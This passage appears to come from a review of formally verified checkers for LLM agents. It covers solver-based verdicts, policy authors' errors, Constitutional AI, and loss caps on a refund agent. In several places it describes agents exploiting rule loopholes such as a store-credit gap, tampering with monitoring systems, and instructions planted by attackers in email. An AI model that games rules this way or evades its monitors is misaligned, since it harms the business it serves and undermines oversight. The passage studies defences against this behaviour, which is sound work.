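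These results support dividing the work between an LLM and a solver, but they are weaker evidence that the translation problem is solved. The solver proves that the verdict follows from the facts and requirements it receives, but an LLM supplied many of those. Zhou and colleagues found that most remaining errors occurred when the LLM split up the request or read the facts. The reference answers came from a majority vote of three AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5, rather than from people. The agents that improved were also responding to FormalJudge's feedback, so a panel of the kind Wan and colleagues propose would help show how much of the gain was real.

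### Authors who make mistakes

Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the 39 papers depends on a trustworthy author having specified the policy correctly. The papers test only whether the mechanism enforces the policy, and none examines a policy that contradicts itself or is too broad because its author was in a hurry. Rashidi suspects that such errors cause at least as much risk as enforcement failures, but nobody has measured them. The suspicion is reasonable, since real developers wrote the fragile lists of forbidden commands. It also suggests that a company with a verified checker may gain more from having a second person read its policy carefully than from a stronger proof.

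### Training agents to respect the purpose of rules

An agent that understood and cared about the purpose of the refund limit would not exploit the store-credit loophole. Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, trains a model to follow principles written in ordinary language, partly using feedback from an AI system that applies those principles. Dantas and colleagues count 58 principles in its constitution. They point out that this flexibility has drawbacks, since principles can conflict and nobody can prove that the model complies with any of them. The changes to training in SocioHack helped only modestly against loopholes.

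Training and checking still work well together, because training can reduce how often the agent uses a gap, while the checker limits the loss from each use. Suppose the checker caps each unapproved payout, of any kind, at $100, and the agent handles 10,000 complaints a month. If the agent abuses the rules in 1% of cases, the shop loses up to $10,000 a month. Training that reduces the rate to 0.1% cuts the maximum loss to $1,000. If the training fails completely and the agent abuses the rules in every case, the checker still limits the loss to $1 million a month.

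A proof meant to hold for any agent can't rely on the agent's training. Moon and Varshney's theorem, for instance, also covers actions that a well-trained model would never choose. One could instead prove a weaker theorem that assumes the agent respects the purpose of the rules. But nobody knows how to verify that assumption for a large neural network, and it could become false if the shop switches to another model or an attacker plants instructions in an email.

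It therefore makes sense to have the checker enforce as many restrictions as possible. Moon and Varshney list irreversible payments, destructive changes to files and tampering with monitoring systems among the harms that have to pass through the checked interface, so a policy can forbid them whatever the agent has learned. Such a policy can't identify misleading messages, so preventing them depends mostly on the agent's training and on whoever reviews what it writes.
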